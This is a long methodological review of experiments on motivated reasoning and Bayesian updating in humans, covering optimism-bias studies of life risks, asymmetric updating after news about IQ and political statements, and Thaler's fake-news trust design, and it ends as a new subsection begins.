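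Neither choice is plainly right. A student who becomes more confident after bad news may have misread the colour of the ball that carried the message, or grown bored, and wrong moves did become more common in the last rounds. But the student may also be showing the directional motive in its strongest form, and excluding them would hide the effect the experiment was designed to detect. A neutral version of the task would show whether wrong moves are also more common after a "no" about a stranger, but this experiment didn't have one. An analyst should choose an exclusion rule before seeing the data and report the results both ways. Mobius and colleagues' gap is less sensitive to this choice, since it appears with and without the excluded students.

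#### Error in the measured prior

People report their priors imprecisely, and this makes δ come out too low. The regression then credits the messages with some of the influence that belongs to the prior. If the true δ is 1, and people's priors are the same on average before good news as before bad, the false gap between the weights is

β_G − β_B = 2 × (1 − estimated δ) × average log prior odds / ln(likelihood ratio)

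The false gap favours good news when the average prior is above 50% and bad news when it is below. In Coutts's experiment, the average prior was 36% and the estimated δ was 0.914, so noise could produce a gap of about −0.14, compared with the actual −0.21. In the Danish experiment, the average prior was 54% and δ was 0.860 with wrong moves included, so noise could produce a gap of about +0.05, roughly half the actual one. These figures are rough because they use the average probability in place of the average log-odds and assume that noise is the only reason δ is below 1. Even so, they show that the same flaw could make one group of people look pessimistic and another optimistic.

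An analyst can correct for measurement error in the reported prior with an instrument, a variable that affects the prior but not the noise in reporting it. Mobius and colleagues randomly assigned nine versions of the IQ test, and students who got a harder one were less confident afterwards. Using test difficulty to predict the prior raised δ from 0.924 to 0.963, and the weights were still unequal, at 0.371 for good news and 0.294 for bad. Measurement error therefore doesn't explain their result. Coutts tried instruments based on earlier beliefs and reports that the conclusions didn't change, so noise is probably not the main reason for Coutts's result either.

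A low δ also makes the weights a poor summary of people's final beliefs. Coutts's participants put more weight on "no", yet their average posterior was 33.8%, slightly above the Bayesian 32.5%. Most of them had priors below 50%, and underweighting those priors raised their average belief by more than the extra weight on "no" lowered it. A reader who saw only the two message weights would have expected an average below the Bayesian one. Reports of such regressions should therefore also give the average belief and the average benchmark.

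#### The mix of messages

The events in Coutts's experiment were unlikely, so 63% of the messages were "no". Participants seemed to discount whichever kind of message they had received less often. In the last round, those who received one "yes" and two "no" messages in total gave weights of 0.305 to "yes" and 0.967 to "no". Those who received two "yes" messages and one "no" gave weights of 0.863 to "yes" and 0.557 to "no".

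The order of the messages also mattered. Among people whose first two messages disagreed, those who heard "no" first gave "no" more weight in the third round, while those who heard "yes" first treated the two alike. Coutts considers this a form of confirmation bias in which people favour evidence that agrees with earlier messages, and suggests it may explain why studies with mostly bad news find a lean towards bad news. Ertac's messages also tended to be negative. The explanation is plausible, but Coutts arrived at it after seeing the results. It also cannot explain why Mobius and colleagues found a lean towards good news, since their good and bad messages were about equally common.

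#### The choice of control

If Coutts had used only the stranger's score as a control, the experiment would have appeared to show a motive, defensive pessimism about oneself, because the gap was −0.244 for people's own scores and −0.023 for a stranger's. But the gaps for the dice events were even larger, which contradicts this reading. Participants also had higher priors about themselves than about strangers, so the two tasks differed in priors as well as in whether people cared.

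A good control therefore needs the same priors, message accuracy and mix of good and bad news as the main task. Accuracy matters because people underweighted strong signals and overweighted weak ones in an experiment by Massey and Wu, cited by Mobius and colleagues. Kozakiewicz's control keeps the topic the same by having people respond to hypothetical messages about their own ability.

#### Whether people expect to learn the truth

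People have less reason to protect their confidence in their intelligence if the experimenter will soon reveal their scores. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, report that Drobner (2022) found stronger asymmetric updating among participants who did not expect to learn the truth at the end of the experiment.

This fits some of the disagreement. Mobius and colleagues combined the students' earnings from several experiments into one payment, so the students could not easily work out how they had done. In Coutts's experiment, participants hoping for $80 could presumably often tell from their payment whether the event had happened. But expectations about learning the truth cannot explain why people gave more weight to "no" about dice when they had no stake in them. Ordinary errors seem to vary between set-ups, and a directional motive, where there is one, adds fairly little to them.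 Researchers can at least control what participants expect within their own study by telling every participant whether they will learn the answer.

### Protecting a belief in other ways

The Danish data suggest that a motive could affect beliefs without making people favour good news. Students were more confident about tests they considered relevant to their field. They also responded somewhat less to all messages about those tests, though the evidence for this is weak. They favoured good news no more on these tests than on others. The pattern held when Buser and colleagues compared the same student across tests, and it resembles the motivated conservatism in Mobius and colleagues' model. However, the higher confidence need not come from a motive, because people may choose fields that need the skills they know they have.

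Conservatism also seems more like a stable personal trait than asymmetry does. Students who underreacted on one test tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37, but a student's lean towards good news on one test barely predicted their lean on the next. An experiment that measures only β_G − β_B could therefore miss much of the variation between people.

Bolte and Fan tested whether a motive affects how people interpret repeated news. After participants took an IQ test, a computer generated two independent reports, one blue and one green, on whether each participant was in the top half. Each report was correct two thirds of the time. The participant received one message from Ann, who always passed on the blue report, and one from Bob, who was equally likely to pass on either report. If the messages agreed, Bob might have repeated the blue report or passed on the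 green one. Someone who wants to feel clever might count two good messages as separate evidence but dismiss the second of two bad messages as a repeat.

This judgement should also depend on the person's prior. For someone who gives herself a 50% chance of being in the top half, the correct probability that two matching messages came from the same report is 64%. If she starts at 80%, it is 61% when both messages are good and 69% when both are bad, because she already expects independent reports to be good. A confident person with no directional motive should therefore be more willing to believe that messages are independent when they are good than when they are bad.

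Bolte and Fan found that participants thought two good messages were more likely to be independent than two bad ones, by about 4 percentage points, and that Bayesian updating could not explain the difference. In the control group, the messages were about a ball drawn from a set of 20, with the share of "top" balls matched to each participant's belief about their own score. The difference disappeared in this group, and the contrast between the groups was statistically clear. Because the control kept the priors and the puzzle the same, this is some of the better evidence that caring about the answer changes how people reason.

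The effect on participants' beliefs about their intelligence was too small to detect, which is expected given the size of the bias. A participant who starts at 50% and sees two good messages should end at 67% if both are the same report and at 80% if they are independent. Raising the probability of independence by 4 percentage points therefore raises the final belief by only about half a point. The bias might matter more outside the laboratory, where people hear the same flattering opinion from many friends and don't know how many formed it independently.

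### Political statements

Hill (2017) argued in *Learning Together Slowly* that no earlier study of how voters learn political facts had measured every input to Bayes' rule, which left the size of any bias uncertain. Hill's design gives people noisy but informative messages about whether factual political claims are true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand adapted this design in *Bayesian or biased?* to test Kahan's idea that skilled reasoners are the most politically biased.

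In the first of two studies, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 statements was to be true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, and half of each kind were true. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which was correct two thirds of the time. They later rated all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%.

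Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. High scorers moved further than low scorers after politically welcome messages and less far after unwelcome ones. In both cases, high scorers were closer to the correct answer under Bayes' rule. Low scorers moved too far on unwelcome news and not far enough on welcome news, so their errors went against their politics. Without this benchmark, the difference between the groups would have looked like skilled reasoners distorting the evidence to suit their politics. Tappin and colleagues concluded that reflective people were more accurate rather than more biased, though the link between test scores and accuracy was clear when they measured errors as differences from the benchmark (p < .001) but uncertain when they used ratios (p = .086).

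People may also change their answers without receiving any news. Someone who gives an unusually high figure the first time will tend to give a lower one later, and an analyst may mistake this for a response to the message. Tappin and colleagues therefore ran another version of the study without any messages. Participants in the main study were also not reminded of the message when they gave their second answer, so those who didn't update may have forgotten it. Mobius and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the new belief straight after each message.

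Participants are harder to convince of a stated accuracy in politics than in a game with coloured balls, because a partisan may not believe that an unwelcome FALSE message is correct two thirds of the time. In their second study, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how informative they considered the messages and used the answers to calculate the benchmark. This allows for sincere distrust, but it misses the effect of a wish that lowers a participant's opinion of the message. The design also cannot detect a wish that had already shaped the prior, as Carla's had.

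## When the task itself creates the asymmetry: estimates of life risks

Much of the news people get about their health or safety consists of statistics about other people, with no stated accuracy for any one person. Psychologists have often used such statistics to test whether people favour good news. Participants estimate their own risk of some misfortune, see the average risk for people like them, and then estimate their own risk again. Critics argue that this task can make a rational participant look optimistic.

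Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, gave the task to 19 people in London. The participants estimated the chance that each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease, would happen to them. After each answer they saw the average probability for someone in similar circumstances. They then went through the events again and gave new estimates. The averages ran from 10% to 70%, and participants could answer only between 3% and 77%, which left about as much room for overestimates as for underestimates.

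The news counted as good if the average was lower than the participant's own estimate, and as bad if it was higher. An average cancer risk of 30%, for example, was good news for someone who had estimated their own risk at 40% and bad news for someone who had said 10%. Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more, on average, after good news. For every point between their first estimate and the average, participants changed their estimate by 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad. By this second measure, all 19 responded more to good news.

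Sharot and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Participants remembered good and bad averages equally well. In half the trials they estimated the chance of the event not happening, so a habit of treating high and low numbers differently could not explain the result. The difference also remained after the researchers adjusted for how common and familiar the events were. But they did not calculate what a Bayesian would have answered.

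### An average is not a personal risk

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the pattern is a statistical artefact. Their objection starts from the fact that people know things about themselves that the average leaves out. Someone without a car has little to learn from the average risk of car theft. In odds form,

own odds = average odds × personal ratio

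The personal ratio is the likelihood ratio of what people know about themselves, such as a family history of a disease. A Bayesian who learns the true average replaces their earlier estimate of the average with it and keeps the same personal ratio.

The table shows three Bayesians who all believe that the average risk of some illness is 10%. They then learn that it is 15%, or that it is 5%.

| Personal ratio | Own risk at first | If the average is 15% | If the average is 5% |
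|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (twice the average odds) | 18.2% | 26.1% (up 7.9 points) | 9.5% (down 8.7 points) |
| 1 (average odds) | 10% | 15% (up 5 points) | 5% (down 5 points) |
| 1/2 (half the average odds) | 5.3% | 8.1% (up 2.8 points) | 2.6% (down 2.7 points) |

Both averages are 5 points away from what these people believed, but only the person with average odds should revise equally in both cases. The person in the first row revises more after good news and therefore looks optimistic, even without any wishful thinking. The person in the last row looks very slightly pessimistic.

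These differences are small. The way the 2011 experiment sorted good news from bad can distort the results more, because it compared the average with people's estimates of their own risk rather than with what they had believed the average to be. Suppose the true average is 30%, and two women each have half the average odds. The first estimated her own risk at 40% and the second at 20%. After learning the average, both should say 17.6%. The first lowers her estimate by 22 points. The second had believed the average was 33%, so the news is mildly good for her, and she lowers her estimate by 2 points. But the experimenter records that she received bad news and moved the wrong way. Together, the two women seem to accept good news and reject bad news, although both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. Adjusting for the distance between the first estimate and the average would not help, since that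 distance is 10 points for both.

*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes a simulation by Shah and colleagues in which this situation arises. The average risk was 30%, and 93% of the 52 artificial Bayesians had personal ratios below 1, so they appeared to be optimists. Garrett and Sharot reply that real participants are different, because the personal ratios in their own data averaged 1.12, which was not reliably different from 1. But an average ratio is a poor guide here, because ratios of 2 and 1/2 cancel each other out yet average 1.25. As Garrett and Sharot acknowledge, people can rate their own risk below the average overall and still have a mean ratio above 1.

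Their stronger answer is that an experimenter can ask people what they think the average is and sort the news into good and bad by comparing it with their estimates. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, tried other definitions of good news and found that people still favoured good news about their own risk. People also revised their estimates of the average asymmetrically, but prior beliefs could account for that. In 2017 Garrett and Sharot calculated Bayesian revisions for 32 participants from the earlier study and found that people's actual revisions were closer to the Bayesian ones after good news than after bad.

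### Room to move

A different artefact arises when most of the averages are low. Sharot and Garrett (2022), in *A guideline and cautionary Note*, give the example of an event with an average of 20%. Someone who first said 50% might come down to 28%, and someone who first said 10% might go up to 18%. The second person has closed more of the gap (80% against 73%) but has moved only 8 points, compared with 22. People will therefore seem to favour good news if the event is unpleasant, and seem pessimistic if it is pleasant.

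Shah and colleagues had reported such a reversal for pleasant events and took it as evidence against a general optimism. Garrett and Sharot attribute the reversal to the low averages in those experiments. They simulated participants who gave a random first answer and then moved to a random point between it and the average. With Shah and colleagues' averages, all 1,000 simulated experiments produced a significant false optimism about unpleasant events and a false pessimism about pleasant ones. With averages centred on the middle of the scale, the rate of such false results was only 5%, as expected by chance.

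The two camps therefore agree that the task alone can produce an asymmetry, but disagree about which versions of it do. The simulation doesn't answer the original objection, because its participants have no personal ratio. They always end up between their first answer and the average, whereas the two women above both had to end up well below the average.

Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment with 142 people and 54 everyday events, pleasant and unpleasant, that might happen in the next month. They took the averages from a survey of 227 similar people and chose events so that these centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.71 and 7.79.

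Good news means a lower number for unpleasant events and a higher number for pleasant ones, so comparing the two gaps roughly separates a preference for good news from a general lean towards lower numbers. If the two effects simply add up, the preference accounts for about 2.5 points and the lean for about 1.6. The estimate for the lean is uncertain, since Garrett and Sharot found no clear difference between the two kinds of event after adjusting for memory and the size of the errors.

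Pleasant events are a good check against a tendency towards low numbers, but they don't remove the problem of personal ratios. Suppose people think their odds of a pleasant event are twice the average, and they learn that the average probability is 50%. They should all revise their own estimates to 67%. Someone who had said 40% gets good news and moves up 27 points. Someone who had said 60% also moves up, by 7 points, even though an average of 50% looks like bad news. People who think they are luckier than average can therefore look biased on both pleasant and unpleasant events while updating correctly. Participants in the new experiment were not asked what they believed the average to be, so its results can't rule this out.

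### Events that nobody cares about

Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, used neutral events as a control. They still found an asymmetry across three preregistered versions of the task with 300 participants in total. People revised their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought. For an unpleasant event, this would have counted as optimism. The result also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways that Burton and colleagues could not interpret.

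In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) dispute this finding. The averages in those experiments were around 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, which favours downward moves. Each participant supplied only about seven neutral events in each direction. The main statistical model also did not allow the asymmetry in revisions to vary between people, which makes chance results look significant too often. Burton and colleagues had run a fourth experiment with 200 people but left it out when they pooled the data. With it included, three of four supplementary analyses narrowly missed significance (p-values of .06 and .07), and the fourth remained significant (p = .001). These results support an asymmetry less strongly than Burton and colleagues reported, but they are hardly evidence that none exists.

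Garrett and Sharot then ran their own version with 100 participants. It used everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent, and kept the scale and range of averages from the 2011 experiment. They analysed only events that the participant had rated as neutral. Participants changed their estimates by about the same amount in both directions (p = .74), and how strongly they responded to each point of error didn't differ significantly either (p = .67).

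Three further analyses of the same answers gave significant results.

| Analysis of neutral events | Average lower than own estimate | Average higher than own estimate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision as a share of the Bayesian revision (median) | 0.46 | 0.67 | .002 |
| Learning rate, adjusted for personal knowledge (median) | 0.58 | 0.80 | .001 |
| Shortfall from the Bayesian revision (mean) | 0.08 | 0.04 | .004 |

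Garrett and Sharot say that the first two results are the opposite of Burton and colleagues' effect and that the third matches it. By their formulas, however, all three mean that people responded less when the average was lower than their own estimate. For unpleasant events, these analyses would be biased towards pessimism even if people's wishes had no effect.

With balanced averages, the two simplest analyses show no asymmetry for neutral events, so the response scale alone is unlikely to explain the large gap found in 2011. But Garrett and Sharot did not preregister the study, and an analyst could have reported either a null result or a strong one by choosing among the five methods.

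### Assigning good and bad news at random

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, give the most convincing reply to the critics. Their 27 participants estimated the average person's risk and their own for each of 80 unpleasant events. They then saw an average that the experimenters had made up and immediately revised the estimate of their own risk. All the earlier figures stayed on the screen, so memory could not affect the revision. For each participant, the experimenters randomly assigned events to bring good or bad news, where good news was an average lower than the participant had estimated.

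| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revision | 7.53 points | 6.45 points |
| Bayesian revision | 11.04 points | 11.97 points |
| Share of the Bayesian revision | 68% | 54% |

A Bayesian with these participants' beliefs would have updated slightly more on bad news, but the participants updated more on good news, so the task reduced the measured asymmetry instead of creating it. The direction of the Bayesian benchmark fits the earlier arithmetic, since participants put their own risk below the average on 56% of trials, and a person with a ratio below 1 should respond more to an upward error.

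This result addresses both the problem of sorting the news and the claim that unequal revisions are simply correct, but it leaves open why people gave bad news less weight. All the events were unpleasant, so bad news was always a number higher than the participant's own estimate, and Kuzmanovic and Rigoux included no neutral events to show whether people discount higher numbers in general. Sixty percent of the participants also said that some of the made-up averages seemed odd. The bad-news averages had a mean of 59%, which is high for events such as cancer and car theft. If participants found those figures less believable than the low ones, they had a reason to revise their estimates less that didn't depend on what they wanted to be true.

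Kuzmanovic and Rigoux did not measure how certain people were, and argue that random assignment should balance out any differences in certainty. Random assignment balances the events, but it cannot make a surprisingly high figure as credible as a surprisingly low one. Running the same design with neutral and pleasant events would settle much of this question.

Differences between groups of people are weaker evidence of directional motives. *A guideline and cautionary Note* mentions that the asymmetry is absent in depression, and *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* found the asymmetry in 58 people tested outside the pandemic but much less of it in 65 tested during it. A change in what people wished for could explain these differences, but depression and a pandemic also change what people believe about their own risk and how much they trust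 official averages. The people tested during the pandemic were more confident in the averages.

### Test the analysis before testing people

Anyone who uses this task should first run the whole analysis on simulated Bayesians and on neutral items. Both should show no asymmetry.

The simulation requires each participant's estimates of their own risk and the average risk. Dividing the odds of the first by the odds of the second gives the personal ratio, and multiplying the odds of the true average by this ratio gives the Bayesian's second answer. The analyst replaces the real second answers with these and runs the same code, including the rules for sorting and excluding trials. Any difference in updating between good and bad news must then come from the task or the analysis.

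The simulation should also include conservative reasoners. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux estimate that their participants made about 61% of the Bayesian revision overall. A reasoner who always made 61% of the revision would show a gap of about −0.6 points, compared with −0.9 for a full Bayesian. Relative to the −0.6 baseline, the observed gap of 1.1 points implies a lean towards good news of about 1.7 points, rather than the 2.0 that the full Bayesian benchmark suggests.

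Neutral items reveal ordinary human errors that the simulation leaves out, such as distrust of high numbers. They need the same scale, spread of averages and number of trials as the items people care about. They can't replace the simulation, because they may miss errors that arise when people think their own chances differ from the average. For example, people may think they are less likely than average to get cancer but that they buy detergent about as often as anyone else.

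If either check produces a gap, the experimenter can change the events or choose another analysis, but should do so before looking at the answers about events that matter to people.

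## Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing

Estimates of life risks are hard to judge because each participant has a different Bayesian benchmark. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2024) avoids this problem by giving participants messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing, whatever their prior beliefs. The benchmark for every participant is therefore no change in belief.

### A guess, a message and a judgement of trust

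Participants first answer a factual question with a number. In one question, they read that the US murder rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guess the rate in 2016, his last year in office. They state the median of their belief, the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They earn 100 points minus the distance between their guess and the answer, so the median is the best guess. If someone thinks the answer is probably above their guess, raising the guess by one would gain them a point more often than it would lose them one.

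A computer then randomly picks either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong. It shows the participant a message from that source stating that the answer is greater or less than their guess, but doesn't reveal the source.

Finally, the participant reports the chance that the message came from True News, in steps of 10 percentage points. This answer earns points under the quadratic score described earlier, and more points mean a better chance of a $10 bonus. Half the participants also guess the number a second time.

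### Why a Bayesian does not move

Suppose a participant gives probability p to the source being True News, and probability q to the answer being above their guess. True News sends "greater" if the answer is above the guess, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. The computer picks the source without regard to the answer, so the chance of seeing "greater" is q if the source is True News and 1 − q if it is Fake News. Bayes' rule then gives

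odds of True News after "greater" = p / (1 − p) × q / (1 − q)

After "less", the second fraction is inverted. If the guess is the participant's median, q is 1/2 and the second fraction equals 1 after either message. The odds stay at p / (1 − p), so the participant trusts both messages equally.

This argument holds for any guess. A Republican who guesses 56 and a Democrat who guesses 50 may disagree about crime, but each receives a message about their own guess, and each considered the two possible messages equally likely. Conservatism, which can hide a small bias in ordinary signal studies, does not affect the test either, because a likelihood ratio of 1 has no effect however much weight a person gives it. A participant might misuse p, for example by drifting towards 50%, but would do so equally after both messages. Thaler therefore tests for a directional motive by comparing people's trust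 in welcome and unwelcome messages.

### Adding the motive

Thaler models a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if they had received an extra signal in favour of what they want to believe:

log odds of True News = log [p / (1 − p)] + φ × [m(true) − m(fake)]

Here m(true) and m(fake) are how attractive the participant finds the conclusions that follow if the message is true and if it is false, respectively. The parameter φ measures how much this attractiveness sways the participant, and is zero for a Bayesian. The last term is the logarithm of M, the multiplier used earlier to represent the effect of a wish.

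Dana, a Republican, guesses that there were 56 murders per million in 2016. She would like the answer to be higher, because that would reflect badly on a Democratic president. She thinks the two sources are equally likely. In 100 such situations, she should expect this:

| Source | Answer above 56 | Answer below 56 |
|---|---|---|
| True News | 25 "greater" messages | 25 "less" messages |
| Fake News | 25 "less" messages | 25 "greater" messages |

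True News sends half of the 50 "greater" messages and half of the "less" messages. A Bayesian in Dana's position would answer 50% in both cases. If Dana's wish multiplies the odds by 1.2 after "greater" and divides them by 1.2 after "less", she will answer 54.5% and 45.5%, a gap of 9 points. She should also raise her guess after "greater", since trusting the source means believing the answer is above 56.

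A wish that only shrinks unwelcome reports, as in Gerber and Green's model, would produce no gap. A wish like Carla's would not produce one either, because it was already part of her prior and would have shaped her stated median. The design therefore detects a wish only if the wish acts again when news arrives, and a null result cannot show whether wishes shaped the prior.

### What about a thousand Americans did

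Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 people who passed attention checks, the political analysis covers the 897 who preferred one party to the other. They considered politically congenial messages 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than uncongenial ones (standard error 0.6). The nine political topics included refugees and crime, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws, and the gap was clear for eight of the nine taken separately (p ≤ .001). In log-odds the gap was 0.45, which corresponds to an M of about 1.25.

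The gap also grew with partisanship. The estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rates the two parties almost equally and 14 points for someone who rates one party 100 out of 100 and the other zero. One third of participants read at the start that the two sources were equally likely, and their gap was the same as everyone else's.

Three neutral questions served as a control. Two asked for the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States, and one asked for a number that a computer would draw at random. Trust in messages about these answers was 3.7 points lower than trust in congenial political messages and 4.8 points higher than trust in uncongenial ones. People therefore seem both to raise their trust in congenial messages and to lower it in uncongenial ones.

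#### Trusting the wrong source

Participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political topics. Someone who guesses 60 when the answer is 53 will hear "less" from True News and "greater" from Fake News, so Fake News always pushes people further in the direction of their error. Thaler argues that people made those errors partly because of what they wanted to believe, and that the same wishes lead them to trust messages that reinforce the errors. About 3.4 points of the difference remained after controlling for whether the message suited the participant's party, perhaps because party is only a rough guide to what a person wants to believe.

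Careless guessing would have had the opposite effect. A person who types a higher number than they believe will expect the answer to be lower, and will tend to trust True News when it confirms this. On the neutral questions, participants trusted True News slightly more, if anything. The political result is therefore some evidence that people's errors tend to match what they wish were true. It doesn't show that the wishes caused the errors, because a person could honestly form a mistaken belief from one-sided news and later become attached to it.

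#### Moving apart without information

Thaler scored each participant's second guess, if they made one, as 1 if it moved in the direction of the message, 0 if it stayed the same and −1 if it moved the other way. The average score was 0.12 higher for congenial messages than for uncongenial ones. It was also 0.06 higher for messages that pointed away from the average guess of all participants than for messages that pointed towards it, so beliefs tended to spread out.

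A participant who thinks a message probably came from True News has equally good reason to follow it whichever direction it points. Participants moved apart because they followed congenial messages more than uncongenial ones. Both differences nearly vanished once the analysis held trust in the source constant, which suggests that people followed congenial messages more because they trusted them more. Unlike the readers in Jern and colleagues' models of rational polarization, these participants moved apart after messages from which they should have learned nothing.

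### A smaller effect in the replication

Thaler registered the 2018 experiment almost two years after collecting the data (*The "Fake News" Effect*, Thaler, 2020). The stronger test is a replication that Thaler preregistered and ran in July 2019 with 982 people who preferred one party over the other. On questions worded exactly as before, they trusted congenial messages 7.1 points more (standard error 1.2). On new or reworded political questions, the gap was 3.5 points (standard error 1.0).

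The gap was again clear for climate change, racial discrimination, refugees and gun laws, but not for murders under Obama, girls' and boys' mathematics grades or journalists' politics. Participants again trusted Fake News more than True News. They were also more likely to follow messages that pointed away from the average guess (p = .031). The evidence that they followed congenial messages more was weaker (p = .055). The replication had no neutral questions. A researcher planning a new study should probably choose a sample size based on a gap of about 5 points, not 9.

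### News that is merely pleasant

If people distort evidence because some beliefs feel good, they should also trust good news about the world. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with the same procedure on more than 1,500 participants. The topics included five-year survival among children with a form of leukaemia, infant mortality, and other people's happiness. Most people presumably want good news on these subjects, but the answers have little to do with their politics or self-image.

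Participants trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so the data rule out all but a very small preference for good news. In the same project, they gave 5.3 points more trust to news that suited their party and 8.5 points more to news that they had done better than expected on the quiz. The political and personal questions show that the procedure could detect a motive in these participants. Without them, the null result for good news might only have meant that the procedure didn't work.

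Some political questions also had a pleasant answer. For example, a high murder rate under Obama is bad news for the country but useful to a Republican. On these questions, the party effect was 5.4 points and the effect of pleasantness was 0.2. Judging by their first guesses, the null result for pleasantness does not seem to come from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out, since people who had guessed too high responded like those who had guessed too low. Pleasantness had a clear effect only on the topic of global poverty, where people trusted the bad news more.

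Thaler then asked separate groups for their predictions about most people. In one survey, 69% predicted that good news of this kind would make people happier, and 10% predicted that bad news would. In the other, only 36% predicted that people would reason in favour of good news, while 30% predicted that they would reason in favour of bad news. For politics, 65% expected people to favour their own party. Thaler concludes that a belief must do more than make people happy to distort their reasoning. It must also serve another purpose, such as supporting their self-image or helping them argue for their side.

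The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiment because they record people's theories about others rather than anyone's feelings. People may also be pleased that more children survive leukaemia without wanting it strongly enough to affect a probability judgement. The result doesn't contradict the studies of life risks, in which the good news was about the participants themselves, but it means an experimenter can't assume a motive exists just because one answer is nicer than the other.

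Motives also differ between people. Thaler (2020), in *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning*, compared how men and women among the 2018 participants judged messages about their own quiz rank. Men trusted flattering messages more than unflattering ones, while women trusted both about equally, and the gender difference was clear (p = .001). On political topics, men and women showed similar gaps in trust. Averaging over everyone would have understated the motive to think well of one's own performance among men and overstated it among women.

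### What if the stated median is slightly wrong?

The proof requires that participants think the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess. Suppose Dana considers the sources equally likely but thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is above her guess. By the formula above, she should then trust "greater" at 54.5% and "less" at 45.5%, which produces the whole 9-point gap without any directional motive. The 5.3-point gap of 2019 would arise if people assigned only a 52.7% chance to the answer being on the congenial side of their guess.

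A tiny error in the reported median is enough to make the message informative. Suppose Dana's belief is bell-shaped with a median of 56, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer is between 50 and 62. If she types 55, she still believes there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is higher. The mistake lowers her score by less than a twentieth of a point out of 100 on average, so the payment gives her almost no reason to avoid it.

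Random errors of this kind would cancel out across participants. Errors would produce the gap only if people understated their own side's position, with Republicans guessing too low a murder rate and Democrats guessing too high. Partisans who exaggerate in support of their party would make the gap smaller. But some people might understate their side's position to look reasonable, and others might do so because they stay too close to the figure of 54 that the question supplies.

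#### Checks on skew and strategy

People may report something other than a median, such as the value they consider most likely. If their belief has a long tail on the congenial side, more than half of the probability could lie beyond that value. Thaler also asked for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and 32% of political guesses were exactly halfway between the two. The gap for these apparently unskewed beliefs was 9.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the others.

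This makes skew an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't detect a shift of the whole belief. If Dana types 49, 55 and 61 instead of 50, 56 and 62, her answers show no skew, but she still produces the gap. Some people may also choose their bounds by adding a number to their guess and subtracting the same number from it, in which case symmetrical bounds reveal little about the belief.

Participants could also misreport on purpose, because the combined payments for the guess and the judgement of trust reward it. Thaler gives the example of someone who is sure that an answer lies between 0 and 20 and considers every value equally likely. An honest guess of 10 earns an average of 95 points, plus 75 for the judgement of trust. A guess of 20 earns an average of only 90, but the person then knows that any "greater" message is false and can earn the full 100 points for trust. Participants had no such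 incentive in the first round, because they did not yet know that a message would follow, and their guesses scored about as well as in later rounds (76.2 points against 75.9).

That comparison is evidence against large distortions. But its standard error was 1 point, more than 20 times the loss from Dana's small error, so it could not have detected an error of that size. However, people who misreport for money have no obvious reason to do so in a partisan direction.

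#### Second thoughts

The message page may also make people think about the question again. If they then think of more arguments for their own side, their median will have moved by the time they judge the source. Thaler found that participants spent almost the same time on the page after congenial and uncongenial messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). They evidently did not think longer about one kind of message, but the objection still holds if they thought again after both. The extra arguments might occur to partisans because they want their side to be right, or simply because of the news they have read.

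Several results suggest that misreported medians are not the full explanation. A general habit of misreporting should also have produced a gap in judgements of pleasant news, but there was none. Eight of the nine political questions showed a clear gap, including at least two of the three that supplied no comparable figure, so staying close to a supplied figure can't explain every topic. For the quiz question, misreporting could explain the result only if men stated a lower rank than they believed, yet their stated ranks were already 5.8 percentile points too high on average.

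Still, none of the checks measures how much of a person's belief lies on each side of the guess. A new study could measure this by showing some participants a second page that has no message and asks how likely the answer is to be above their guess. If they give the congenial side 50% on average, the objection fails. If they give it 54.5%, the objection accounts for the original result, though the experimenter would still have to find out whether people had honestly reconsidered or had favored the side they wanted to be true. The answers would also provide a correct benchmark for each person, since the formula works for any q.

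### Other readings of the gap

#### What participants understood by "Fake News"

Some participants may have ignored the instruction that Fake News is always wrong. A Bayesian who thought it sent random messages would still trust congenial and uncongenial messages equally. The more serious possibility is that these participants expected it to be biased against their party. A Bayesian who thinks that Fake News sends uncongenial messages 59% of the time, whatever the truth, should trust congenial messages at 55% and uncongenial ones at 46%, which again gives a 9-point gap without a directional motive.

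Thaler tested whether people believed Fake News was biased by checking whether they followed congenial messages more than uncongenial ones at the same level of trust. They did not clearly do so, though Thaler acknowledges the estimates are imprecise. This test would miss the misreading just described, because a source that ignores the truth is equally uninformative whichever message it sends. The results for quiz performance are harder to explain by this misreading, since few people would expect Fake News to be biased against their own score. Calling the sources A and B would remove most of the problem.

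#### Supporting one's side

Participants may also have called congenial messages true to support their party. Overstating trust by 4.5 points loses them only 0.2 points out of 100 on average. Thaler replies that people also moved their second guesses in the congenial direction, and that someone who had already stated a party-friendly belief would have no reason to do this. But a participant who has just called a message true may adjust the guess to be consistent. Repeating the experiment with a much larger bonus would be a better test.

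#### Confirmation bias about the wider story

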